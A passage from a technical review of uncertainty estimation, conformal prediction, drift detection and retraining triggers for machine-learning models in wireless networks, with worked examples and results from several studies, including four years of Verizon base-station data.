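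### A better score allows more power

The score affects the size of the set but not the coverage guarantee. Suppose the gain is usually 1 but drops to 0.2 one time in five, when an obstacle blocks the path. A model that outputs a single value might predict the average, 0.84. A set symmetric around this value must reach down to 0.2 to include the drops, so it also reaches up to 1.48, a gain that never occurs. The device then transmits at a power of 1/1.48, or about 0.68.

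Simeone and colleagues instead sample several possible futures from the same model and score a candidate gain by its distance from the nearest sample. This gives two short ranges, for example 0.15 to 0.25 and 0.95 to 1.05. The device can now transmit at 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95, about 40% more power with the same model and guarantee. The multi-sample score also allowed clearly higher power on the simulated channel they plot.

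### How drift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet this condition, but data from a changing network do not, because later examples are likely to differ from earlier ones.

Suppose 80% of the calibration examples come from pedestrians and 20% from drivers, and an error bar of 3 decibels covers 95% of the pedestrians' gains and 70% of the drivers'. Overall coverage is 90%. If half the users are drivers a month later, coverage falls to 82.5%, and if all of them are, it falls to 70%. The error bars stay at 3 decibels, so their width doesn't reflect the change.

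Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give a bound on the damage when only the inputs shift:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. In the example with equal numbers of pedestrians and drivers, d = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the guaranteed coverage is 60%. The actual coverage is 82.5%, but an operator without true answers from the new conditions could rely only on the guaranteed 60%.

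### Calibrating for a context without data

*Weighted conformal prediction* restores the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble current conditions. When the share of drivers rises from 20% to 50%, each driver's score gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each pedestrian's score gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This raises the threshold towards the drivers' larger errors.

Calculating these weights requires knowing the new distribution. Yoo and colleagues instead estimate them from a description of the current context, such as the users' location and speed. They train a neural network on past contexts to tell which of two contexts an input came from, given descriptions of both. The network's odds give the weights, even for a context where the operator has no data yet.

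| Task | Tolerated error | Plain conformal prediction | Context-dependent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a device's traffic type (4 options) | 10% | Missed the target | Met it with 1.26 options on average |
| Predict which user a scheduling app will pick (32 options) | 20% | Missed the target | Met it with fewer than 3 options on average |
| Decode a short message under bursts of interference (256 options) | 10% | 15.1% error | Neared the target as the number of training contexts grew |

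The traffic task used measurements from a real 5G network, with calibration data from driving users and test data from stationary users in a residential area. A simpler remedy, which lowers the tolerated error by the estimated distance d, also met the target, but its sets contained 1.54 options on average. In the scheduling task, Yoo and colleagues used the sets to estimate the delay that the app would cause. Estimates based on plain conformal prediction were always too low.

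The method assumes a covariate shift, so it does not protect against concept shift. The guarantee also weakens by the amount of error in the estimated weights, and the operator cannot measure that error without data from the new context.

### Moving the threshold after every error

*Online conformal prediction* makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the width of the error bar after each prediction, once the true value is known. In its simplest form, the rule is

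w_{t+1} = w_t + γ(e_t − α),

where w_t is the width on either side of the prediction, γ is a step size, and e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the error bar and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 decibels, a miss widens the bar by 0.45 decibels and a hit narrows it by 0.05. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the width stays level only if one prediction in ten is a miss.

Adding up the steps gives

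(share of misses) − α = (w_{T+1} − w_1) / (γT).

The error bar cannot keep widening forever, because once it is wide enough to contain every possible value, it shrinks again. If its width stays within 10 decibels of the starting value, the share of misses after 10,000 predictions is within 0.2 percentage points of the target, however the channel changed. After 100 predictions, the same formula allows a deviation of up to 20 percentage points.

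This guarantee covers only the long-run error rate, so the error bars can still be unreliable at any given moment. If a sudden change makes the bar 4.5 decibels too narrow, at least ten misses must occur before it is wide enough, and these could cause a burst of interference for the licensed user. A useless predictor can also meet the guarantee. If it includes every possible value nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, its error rate is exactly 10%.

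The rule also needs feedback. Predictions of received signal strength are easy to check because the receiver measures the strength soon afterwards. Cohen and colleagues tested online conformal prediction on this task with over-the-air measurements, and it reached the target coverage with error bars hardly wider than those of an uncorrected model. The unlicensed device cannot check its predictions as easily because the interference occurs at the licensed user's receiver. It would need reports from that user or some other measurement of the channel between them.

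Simeone and colleagues apply a variant to beam selection, in which the base station tests a set of candidate beams and uses the best. The rule adjusts the set according to the signal quality lost by leaving out better beams, with a target loss of 10% on a normalised scale. Measuring this loss requires occasionally testing all the beams. The average loss approached the target over 10,000 steps. A version with a separate threshold for each kind of input also approached the target but used smaller sets, so the base station sent fewer pilots.

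### Set size as a monitoring signal

A larger set means the model cannot narrow down the answer, so set size could measure uncertainty at run time. Gohil and colleagues used the width of such an interval to decide when a data centre should ignore a model. Whether this works depends on the score. If the score is the absolute error and the threshold is fixed, every interval has the same width, so the width gives no information about individual inputs.

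Sets based on a model's probabilities do vary with the input. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts which of four channels is best. Suppose calibration has set the threshold at 20%, so the set includes every channel with at least that probability. The set then contains only the first channel if the probabilities are 90%, 2%, 5% and 3%, but all four if they are 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%.

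With a threshold of 40%, however, the second prediction gives an empty set. This can happen when a model is so accurate on the calibration data that only confident answers pass the threshold. A monitor that flags only large sets would then miss the most uncertain inputs, so it should flag empty sets too.

Set size also has the weaknesses of the probabilities used to compute it. A confidently wrong model produces small sets, and a pure concept shift leaves the sizes unchanged. The interval width in online conformal prediction is a more reliable signal because it responds to observed errors. If the width doubles and stays there, the model has become worse, and the operator has grounds to retrain it. But an operator who receives the true values could also monitor the errors directly.

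### Fixing the size and estimating the risk

Often a network cannot choose the size of the set freely. A base station may have time to test only two beams, however uncertain the model is. Su and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure: they fix the size first and then estimate the probability that the true answer is missing. With the score s = −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for an answer, their basic estimate is

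risk = (Σ sᵢ + q) / ((N + 1) q).

The sum runs over the scores of the true answers in N calibration examples, and q is the score of the most probable answer left out of the set. For example, if 99 calibration examples have an average score of 0.3 and the most probable excluded beam has a probability of 5%, q is about 3 and the estimated risk is (29.7 + 3)/300, or 11%. If that beam has a probability of 25%, the estimated risk is 22%. The network can use this estimate to decide for each user whether two beams are enough.

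The method guarantees an average score of at most 1, where each case scores 1 divided by the reported risk if the set misses the true answer, and 0 otherwise. A miss after a reported risk of 1% scores 100, so the method cannot often report a low risk and be wrong. This is weaker than guaranteeing a correct risk for every input, which is impossible in general.

Su and colleagues compared this conformal estimate with the model's own estimate, the total probability it gives to the excluded answers. They tested both on finding the Wi-Fi subcarrier hit by interference, locating a user close to a large antenna array, and choosing among eight beams. The conformal estimate met the guarantee in all three tasks. The model's own estimate often failed to meet it, most severely in localisation, where many misses occurred when the reported risk was close to zero.

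The basic estimate is often too cautious. In the beam test, a refined version was about as accurate as the model's own estimate and still met the guarantee. In all the tests, calibration and test data came from the same distribution, so the results do not show how reliable the estimated risks are under drift.

### Calibrated risk and failed transmissions

A network can also act on a single probability. Raina and colleagues study a user that takes the first channel whose predicted probability of failure is at most q, or the last channel if none passes. The *outage probability* is the probability that the chosen channel cannot carry the requested data rate.

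They prove that with a perfectly calibrated predictor and an unlimited number of channels, the outage probability equals the average prediction among the channels that pass. It therefore cannot exceed q, and an operator who wants at most 1% outage can simply set q = 0.01. With n channels, it is

P = m(1 − F)^(n−1) + a(1 − (1 − F)^(n−1)),

where m is the average prediction over all channels, F the share of channels that pass, and a the average prediction among those.

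Suppose the predictor gives 60% of channels a failure probability of 1% and the other 40% a probability of 30%, and q is 5%. Then m = 0.126, F = 0.6 and a = 0.01. With four channels, the outage probability is 1.7%. With two, it is 5.6%, which is above q even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated. This happens because the user too often has to take the last channel unchecked.

Recalibration changes the best q but cannot lower the minimum outage probability. In simulations with four channels, the original predictor achieved its lowest outage at q = 0.5. After isotonic regression, the lowest outage was the same but occurred at q = 0.001. With recalibration, the operator can derive q from the target instead of finding it by trial and error.

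The predictor is useful only if the channels it accepts fail less often on average than those it rejects. This condition depends on how the predictor ranks channels, so a badly calibrated predictor can meet it.

Lowering outage requires a predictor that better separates good channels from bad ones. Raina and colleagues tested one trained with a loss function designed for this purpose by sending video over simulated fading channels. With it, playback failed 0.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% and 3.2% for predictors trained with standard loss functions and 6.8% when the user always took the first channel. But all three predictors used q = 0.5, the value the special loss function was designed for. In the four-channel simulations, its advantage over one of the standard loss functions shrank at lower values of q and sometimes reversed, so the video test probably overstates the advantage.

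### A false-alarm budget for intrusion detection

Conformal thresholds can also limit false alarms. *Toward Reliable Intrusion Monitoring for O-RAN Based Networks* (2026) describes a detector that could run as an xApp. Its autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, learns to reproduce benign traffic. The detector combines the reconstruction errors of all traffic features into one score, using the same Mahalanobis distance as the Composite Drift Index.

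The threshold comes from benign traffic alone. With 999 benign calibration samples and a 1% limit on false alarms, it is the 990th smallest score. At the same limit, the detector caught more attacks in 5G traffic than a conformal detector with a simpler score. The squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so an engineer can see which features caused an alarm. The detector runs in microseconds, fast enough for the near-real-time controller.

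A 1% false alarm budget can be too high for a controller that acts automatically, since a detector that checks 100 samples a second would raise a false alarm about once a second. The guarantee does not cover the share of attacks detected. It also requires future benign traffic to be exchangeable with the calibration samples, so a popular new application could push the false alarm rate over the budget.

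### Detecting harm from a few true labels

Drift can void all the offline guarantees, so an operator needs a separate check on whether the error has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas argued in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that such a check should ignore benign shifts and allow continuous monitoring without increasing false alarms. Their method uses true labels, which may arrive late or in batches. Zhang and colleagues developed *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, which adds unlabelled data to reduce the number of true labels needed.

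A second model, or the monitored model itself, supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled data. These may be wrong, so the monitor uses the truly labelled examples to measure and remove their bias:

estimated error = (synthetic error on unlabelled data) + (true error − synthetic error on labelled data).

Suppose the monitored model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 9% of 1,500 unlabelled examples. On 100 labelled examples, it disagrees with the synthetic labels on 8% but is wrong on 12%, so the synthetic labels understate its error there by 4 percentage points. Adding this difference gives an estimated error of 9 + (12 − 8) = 13%. The estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the synthetic labels are, and accurate labels make it less noisy than an estimate from the 100 labelled examples alone.

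The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error since deployment that holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the nominal error plus the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tested it with one true label and 15 unlabelled examples per step:

| Task | Error becomes harmful | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
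|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Question answering by a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the image test. The settings allowed a 25% probability of ever giving a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

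The benefit depends on the labelling model. In the question-answering task, the average time to the alarm ranged from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest. If the labelling model is inaccurate, relying fully on synthetic labels can raise the alarm later than using true labels alone. The monitor therefore multiplies both synthetic terms by a weight based on how closely synthetic and true errors have matched in past data.

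In Zhang and colleagues' simulated uplink, an alarm means that the base station should re-estimate the channel's covariance, which its channel estimates depend on. Re-estimating takes 500 pilots, while the monitor uses one extra pilot per block. Monitoring therefore saves pilots only if alarms are rare and the base station would otherwise re-estimate more often than once every 500 blocks.

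## When to retrain: uncertainty triggers and four years of operator data

A network operator can retrain a model on fixed dates, when its measured error rises, or when its uncertainty changes. Fixed dates need no monitoring, but they don't take into account whether conditions have changed. Measured error shows whether the model has become worse, but operators can measure it only while true answers, or *labels*, keep arriving. An uncertainty trigger needs no labels until the retraining itself.

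Some systems test the inputs instead. Gudepu, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2024), in *Generative-AI for AI/ML Model Adaptive Retraining in Beyond 5G Networks*, trained a neural network to generate traffic like that in a model's training data. They retrained the model when a statistical test showed that incoming traffic no longer resembled the generated traffic. This trigger can also react to harmless shifts in the inputs, as the novelty monitors for channel estimators did. The break-even rule for those estimators addresses the separate question of whether retraining is worthwhile.

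### A change in average uncertainty

Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, proposed Uncertainty Drift Detection for cases where labels are expensive but experts can supply them on request. It processes each new input as follows:

1. Run Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes for a classification or 100 for a numerical prediction, and average the results.
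2. Compute the uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average for a classification and the variance across the passes for a number.
3. Add this value to the data of a change detector called ADWIN.
4. If ADWIN reports a change, obtain labels for the most recent inputs, equal to 1% of the whole stream, and retrain on these and the original training data.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", dates from 2007. It keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits them into an older and a newer part with different means. In its basic form, for values between 0 and 1, it reports a change if the means differ by more than

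ε = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their sum and δ sets the sensitivity. With δ = 0.002 and 200 values in each part, the means must differ by 0.26. With 2,000 in each part, a difference of 0.09 is enough. After a change, ADWIN discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, so ADWIN detects large changes quickly and small ones eventually.

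This form of the trigger has two weaknesses. ADWIN reacts to a fall in uncertainty as well as a rise. For classification, the entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, so noisier data can cause retraining that will not help.

### Tests on twelve data streams

Baier and colleagues first tested their uncertainty trigger on two artificial streams with known drift points. It detected every harmful drift and ignored the benign ones. KSWIN, a test that compares recent inputs with earlier ones, gave 17 false alarms on one stream and 11 on the other. But it was faster, with average delays of 66 and 50 samples, compared with 133 and 247 for the uncertainty trigger. The researchers created the drifts by changing the input distribution, so even the harmful ones were detectable in the inputs.

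They then used ten real streams, including records of network connections in which a model had to recognise 22 types of attack. Nobody knows exactly when these streams drifted, so the researchers compared prediction accuracy. The table shows results for four of the streams, with the number of retrainings in brackets. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing.

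| Stream | Never retrained | Evenly spaced | Input test | Uncertainty | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.873 (20) | 0.772 (20) | 0.964 (20) | 0.984 (61) |
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.362 (13) | 0.254 (13) | 0.436 (13) | 0.471 (45) |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.469 (39) | 0.325 (39) | 0.484 (39) | 0.480 (49) |
| Insects, sudden temperature changes | 0.452 | 0.475 (9) | 0.456 (9) | 0.516 (9) | 0.497 (9) |

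With equal numbers of retrainings, uncertainty was the best trigger on nine of the ten streams and tied with the input test on the tenth. On six of the eight classification streams, the input test did worse than retraining on random dates. Measured error was a better trigger than uncertainty on six of the ten streams, but usually with more retrainings.

The uncertainty trigger saves fewer labels than this suggests. Each retraining uses labels for 1% of the stream, so 39 retrainings can require labels for up to 39% of it. Retraining can also increase the error. On a stream of air quality measurements, the uncertainty trigger reduced the error by less than 2% compared with never retraining, and every other retraining strategy increased it.

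### Better calibration without better timing

Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with five uncertainty methods on seven real streams in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*. A single network's softmax entropy worked about as well as Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble of three networks, and the ensemble took more than twice as long to run. The best-calibrated method had a much lower expected calibration error on nearly every stream, but its retraining dates were no better overall. ADWIN detects only changes in the average uncertainty, so it can work even when the estimates are consistently too low.

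Winter and colleagues also compared the retraining dates chosen by the best-calibrated method with the same number of evenly spaced dates. The dates based on uncertainty were clearly better on three streams, worse on two, and about the same on the other two. In both streams where they were worse, the temperature rose in repeated cycles, and regular retraining may suit regular changes. Any new trigger should therefore have to beat a schedule with the same number of retrainings.

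No label-free trigger can detect pure concept shift. Baier and colleagues acknowledge this but assume that such shifts are rare. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, proves that no combination of uncertainty scores, however many predictions they come from, can detect such a shift better than chance. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept shifts produced exactly zero change in every label-free signal tested.

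Uncertainty triggers can also work poorly under partial concept shifts. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compared an entropy-based trigger with daily retraining. On artificial, financial and web-traffic data, the trigger performed nearly as well as daily retraining with a small fraction of the retrainings. It did much worse on heart recordings, where the relation between signals and labels drifted.

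### Confident answers used as labels

Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, use a model's own confident answers in place of labels. In the current version, from 2026, their Confidence-Filtered Pseudo-Label Transfer works as follows:

1. Run the deployed model on a new batch of unlabelled data and keep only the answers with at least 90% confidence. These serve as *pseudo-labels*.
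2. Train a second classifier, made of decision trees, on the original labelled data for five rounds. After each round, record its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.
3. Copy this classifier, train the copy on the pseudo-labelled data for five rounds and record its F1 scores on those data.
4. Average the absolute gaps between the two series of scores, and signal retraining if the average exceeds 0.5.

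In formula form, the score is

U = (1/5) Σ |F_i − F′_i|,

where F_i is the F1 score in round i on the original data and F′_i the score on the new batch. Here is a made-up example with one familiar and one drifted batch:

| Round | Original data | Familiar batch | Gap | Drifted batch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
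| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.58 |

The familiar batch scores 0.10, so the operator keeps the model. The drifted batch scores 0.58, so the operator retrains it.

With too many rounds, the copy learns the new batch too, which closes the gap and lowers the score even though the deployed model is just as outdated. Tziouvaras and colleagues chose five rounds partly by testing on drifted batches from the localisation data they also used for evaluation, so their results on that data may be too optimistic.

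### Results on localisation and link faults

The first test was localisation from Bluetooth signal strength. The deployed model learned ten positions, and ten of the 30 later batches also contained measurements from new positions. The second test was detecting faults in wireless links. The model learned three classes, and five of the eight later batches included new types of fault. The table gives each detector's F1 score for deciding which batches had drifted. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

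| Detector | Localisation | Link faults |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-Filtered Pseudo-Label Transfer | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| TabAutoDrift | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DDM, using the model's confidence | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| CUSUM, using the inputs | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| An alarm for every batch | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The published ranges, 0.88 to 0.94 for localisation and 0.80 to 1.00 for link faults, therefore cover two detectors. TabAutoDrift, the researchers' other method, trains part of a neural network on the new inputs, then measures how this changes the network's learning of the original data. It doesn't use the deployed model's answers.

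The localisation result is stronger evidence than the link-fault result. Neither new detector gave a false alarm in 20 batches without drift, and the pseudo-label method caught eight of the ten batches with drift. One of the two it missed had the smallest share of new positions, 10%. The perfect score on link faults comes from only eight batches, and raising an alarm for every batch would have scored 0.77.

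Tziouvaras and colleagues also calculated a reward that gives more weight to drifts where retraining would improve the model more. On localisation, the pseudo-label method scored 4.28 and ADWIN 4.0. This lead is much smaller than the one in F1 because ADWIN mostly missed drifts where retraining would have helped less.

### When confident answers are wrong

Pseudo-labels are circular because the method evaluates a model against labels that the model itself produced. Suppose measurements from a new position closely resemble those from position 3. The deployed model labels them "position 3" with 95% confidence, and the second classifier, which was trained on the same original data, gives the same label. The copy then scores well, the gap stays small and the operator gets no alarm. If the deployed model instead has low confidence in its labels for the new measurements, the 90% filter removes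 them, so the test excludes the clearest sign of trouble.

An alarm therefore occurs only when the second classifier has difficulty reproducing the first one's confident answers. Like disagreement in an ensemble, this signal fails when both models make the same mistake. In a pure concept shift, the deployed model gives the same pseudo-labels as before, so the score does not change.

The experiments show that circularity does not always prevent detection. The deployed model had no correct label for new positions or faults, so all its confident answers about them were wrong. The method still caught 13 of 15 drifted batches. But every drift in these tests came from new classes. The researchers did not test a shift in which familiar positions produce different signals, for example after someone moves a transmitter, and they list other kinds of drift as future work.

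Averaging F1 over classes could also cause false alarms. Suppose users visit only four of the ten positions one afternoon. If the score counts the six absent positions as zero, the copy's F1 cannot exceed 0.4. If F1 on the original data were 0.95, the gap would be at least 0.55, and the operator would retrain a model that still works.

### New applications in a traffic classifier

A classifier that identifies applications from encrypted traffic becomes stale whenever developers release new applications. Yang and Rossi (2022), in *Quality Monitoring and Assessment of Deployed Deep Learning Models for Network AIOps*, studied this problem at Huawei by training a classifier on the 200 most popular applications in the company's data and testing it with 37,000 traffic flows from 635 others. The classifier has no correct label for an application outside its list, so traffic from a new application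 almost always leads to an error.

Their preferred signal is how much training on a new input would change the last layer of the neural network. This signal ranked unknown applications above known ones significantly better than softmax confidence did, with a similar amount of computation. Both methods can check more than 100,000 flows per second, while methods that compare each flow with clusters of known traffic can check about 100.

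To judge the whole model, Yang and Rossi track these checks over time. If α is the share of unknown flows and the detector makes no mistakes, the average of its yes-or-no results is α and their skewness is

√((1 − α)/α) − √(α/(1 − α)).

The skewness measures how lopsided the results are. It is 2.7 when 10% of flows are unknown, 9.8 at 1% and 100 at 0.01%. A single unknown flow among thousands barely moves the average but visibly raises the skewness. The researchers therefore use skewness as an early warning and the average as a sign of serious decline.

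False alarms weaken the early warning. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of known flows, an unknown share of 0.01% raises the flagged share only from 1% to about 1.01%, and the skewness is about 9.8 with or without the new applications. The signal is more useful for deciding which deployed model most urgently needs new labels, one of the uses Yang and Rossi propose.

### Four years of forecasts at a US operator

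Forecasts are different because they can be checked against later measurements. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2023) used such checks in a study with the US operator Verizon. The data were daily records from January 2018 to March 2022 for up to 898 4G base stations in and around a large city, with 224 KPIs per station. The models forecast six of these KPIs 180 days ahead, because the operator needs about that long to plan and build new capacity.

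All the models drifted. The average error of one model, which forecast download volume, rose from 0.102 to 0.136 of the normal range during the COVID-19 lockdown in April 2020. It fell to 0.089 by October and reached 0.145 in January 2022. Training on a year of data instead of a week made almost no difference to the average error. Newer training data did not always reduce the error. During the lockdown, a model trained on data up to January 2019 had an error of 0.169, compared with 0.133 for one trained on data up to July 2018.

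The researchers then retrained the models on a schedule, each time using the latest 14 days of data. The table shows how the average error changed compared with a model that they never retrained:

| Interval (retrainings) | Download volume | Peak users | Throughput | Connection set-up | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (169) | −40% | −55% | −27% | −48% | +48% | 0% |
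| 30 days (39) | −31% | −44% | −21% | −40% | −1% | +3% |
| 90 days (13) | −17% | −16% | −19% | −27% | +8% | +42% |
| 365 days (3) | −2% | −5% | −11% | −12% | −6% | +6% |

Weekly retraining was the best schedule for every KPI except dropped calls, where it raised the error by nearly half, but for gaps in voice calls it was hardly better than never retraining. Dropped calls and gaps in voice calls come in bursts, so two weeks of data can be misleading about what is normal.

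However, the figures for these two KPIs are unstable. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues report that the error for voice gaps fell by 3% instead of rising by 42%, with what appears to be the same 90-day schedule, model type and data set. Results also depend on the model. Monthly retraining of a recurrent neural network, on a fixed set of 412 stations, raised the error for five of the six KPIs. The study shows that frequent retraining does not reliably correct drift, but it does not show that frequent retraining usually makes forecasts worse.

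### Choosing the training data as well as the date

LEAF, short for Local Error Approximation of Features, retrains when the measured error changes and also selects the training data:

1. KSWIN checks whether the distribution of recent forecasting errors differs from that of earlier ones.
2. If it does, LEAF ranks the input KPIs by their importance to the model, groups correlated ones and picks the most important from each group.
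3. It divides the range of the chosen KPI into bins and computes the model's recent error in each.
4. It removes old training examples from the bins with large errors.
5. It fills the gaps with recent examples, drawing most heavily from the same bins, and retrains.

In early 2022, for example, the download forecasts had become much worse for busy stations, and the largest errors were mostly in the suburbs. LEAF would replace old examples from busy stations and keep those from quiet stations, which were still useful, whereas scheduled retraining would discard all the old examples.

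The next table gives results for the 412 stations that have records for the whole period. The model is CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. "Error trigger" means retraining on the latest 14 days of data whenever KSWIN detects a change in the error.

| KPI | Every 30 days | Error trigger | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −30% (39) | −32% (27) | −33% (28) |
| Peak users | −45% (39) | −35% (25) | −47% (35) |
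| Throughput | −20% (39) | −24% (28) | −24% (31) |
| Connection set-up | −35% (39) | −38% (25) | −38% (31) |
| Dropped calls | +2% (39) | −4% (17) | −4% (9) |
| Gaps in voice calls | +3% (39) | +45% (17) | −6% (19) |

For download volume, throughput and connection set-up, the error trigger alone achieved nearly all the improvement. LEAF's data selection mattered most for peak users and voice gaps. On the larger data set, to which the operator kept adding stations, basic LEAF did worse than the error trigger on four of the six KPIs. A version that used several groups of input KPIs did better on five, but the researchers chose the number of groups for each KPI based on which gave the best results. The evidence for using measured error as a trigger is therefore stronger than the evidence for LEAF's data selection.

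The choice of change detector also matters. ADWIN, applied to the same errors, detected no changes for dropped calls or voice gaps and at most eight for any other KPI. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weekly cycles and irregular noise.

### The price of a retraining

Liu and colleagues call weekly retraining very costly, but computation doesn't seem to be the reason, since they timed one retraining at 114 seconds and all 169 would take just over five hours. *When to retrain a machine learning model* lists other drawbacks, including the time experts spend, the work of collecting and cleaning data, and the risk that a new model will fail. It also warns that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive, because they can't be adjusted for its cost.

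The paper derives a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

r ≤ T − √(a/L).

Here a is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the largest change in error from using the next period's training data. Suppose a retraining costs as much as a period of wrong predictions (a = 1), and each new data set changes the error by at most one percentage point (L = 0.01). Over ten periods, r ≤ 10 − √100 = 0, so the operator should not retrain, however much drift a detector finds.

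*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a later paper on forecasting, also relies on measured results. It compared retraining an industrial capacity forecaster every month with retraining it when a change was detected in the measurements. Retraining after detected changes was less frequent and usually gave similar accuracy. In one case, though, the first retraining came so soon after a change that the new data did not yet show the new pattern. Faster detection therefore helps only if the operator then waits for enough data before retraining.

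Full retraining is not always necessary. The system in *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) continually makes small updates and switches to larger ones when a test on its loss detects drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses recent errors to correct its forecasts.

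### A trigger that learns from its mistakes

Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026), in *ADORN*, replace the fixed trigger with a reinforcement learning agent, which could run as an rApp. The agent receives the mean and variance of the current traffic, rounded so that there are only eight possible states. Each state has its own forecasting network. The agent decides whether to retrain that network, then earns a reward that depends on whether the measured forecast error was above 25%:

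| Forecast error | Reward for retraining | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 × 0.05 + 50 = 65 | −(500 × 0.05 + 50) = −75 |
| 17% | −(200 × 0.08 + 50) = −66 | 100 × 0.08 + 20 = 28 |

The agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state and increasingly picks the better one. The researchers trained it for 300 episodes on traffic from Colosseum, a large radio network emulator:

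| Policy | Retrainings per episode | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Choose at random | About 4 | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 1–3 | 17–18% |

ADORN avoided most of the retrainings, but its error was about two percentage points higher. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, which is to retrain whenever the error exceeds 25%. The system measures the error before the agent acts, so this rule would earn the higher reward at every step.

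A learned policy could still be useful where errors can't be measured during operation, because it needs only traffic statistics once trained. It would be an input-based trigger that has learned which traffic tends to cause errors. The experiment did not test the policy under new conditions. The same eight traffic patterns returned in every episode in a different order, so retrainings may have fallen partly because the eight networks had already learned those patterns.

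*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also learns a trigger from forecast errors. One version learns from past cases in which the researchers compared the later losses of the old model and a retrained one to see whether retraining would have helped. ADORN's reward, by contrast, depends only on whether the error was above the threshold.

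### Matching the trigger to the supply of labels

Yang and Rossi note that labels are easy to collect for forecasts and can be costly for classification. This difference should largely determine the trigger:

| Supply of true answers | Example | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive soon without extra work | Traffic and throughput forecasts | Measured error |
| Arrive months later | Capacity forecasts 180 days ahead | Measured error, with uncertainty as a warning in the meantime |
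| Available for known symbols only | Receivers and channel estimators | Error on pilots |
| Available on request at a price | Positions, names of applications | Uncertainty or novelty, confirmed by a small labelled sample |

When labels arrive often, uncertainty adds little to the retraining decision because the operator can measure the model's error directly. Measured error also reveals pure concept shifts, which uncertainty cannot detect. When labels arrive late, the operator may already have built equipment based on a bad forecast by the time the error appears. High uncertainty could justify a more cautious plan, but Liu and colleagues did not test such a signal.

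A neural receiver can measure its error on pilots without external labels. This error is a more reliable basis for retraining than a comparison of the receiver's confidence with a conventional receiver's, because that comparison can fail when the neural receiver is confidently wrong.

If labels are expensive, an operator can check a small labelled sample after an uncertainty alarm before deciding whether to retrain. Suppose a classifier is normally wrong 10% of the time, and the operator labels 100 recent inputs chosen at random. If the error rate has not changed, about ten of the classifier's answers will be wrong, with a standard error of three. Twenty wrong answers would be strong evidence of a harmful shift, while ten would suggest that the shift is benign and that the operator can avoid labelling a full training set. Labelling a few random inputs at regular intervals, even without an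 alarm, would help detect concept shifts that leave the uncertainty unchanged.

A retrained model should also replace the old one only if it performs better on fresh labels, since the monitor for channel estimators rejected most of its attempted updates. If the operator can't get labels at all, it can neither make this comparison nor retrain in the usual way, so an alarm can only start a fallback.

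## What standards ask for and what testbeds have run

A monitoring signal is useful only if it reaches the function that decides what to do, and that function often comes from a different company than the model. 3GPP began adding AI features to its specifications in Release 17, according to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025). One of these specifications, TS 28.105, defines how an operator supervises models in the radio access network, the 5G core and the management system. The European standards institute ETSI published the October 2025 version as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). The specification treats the algorithm inside a model as the supplier's property and standardises only the information and commands that functions exchange.

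### Measured performance as the trigger

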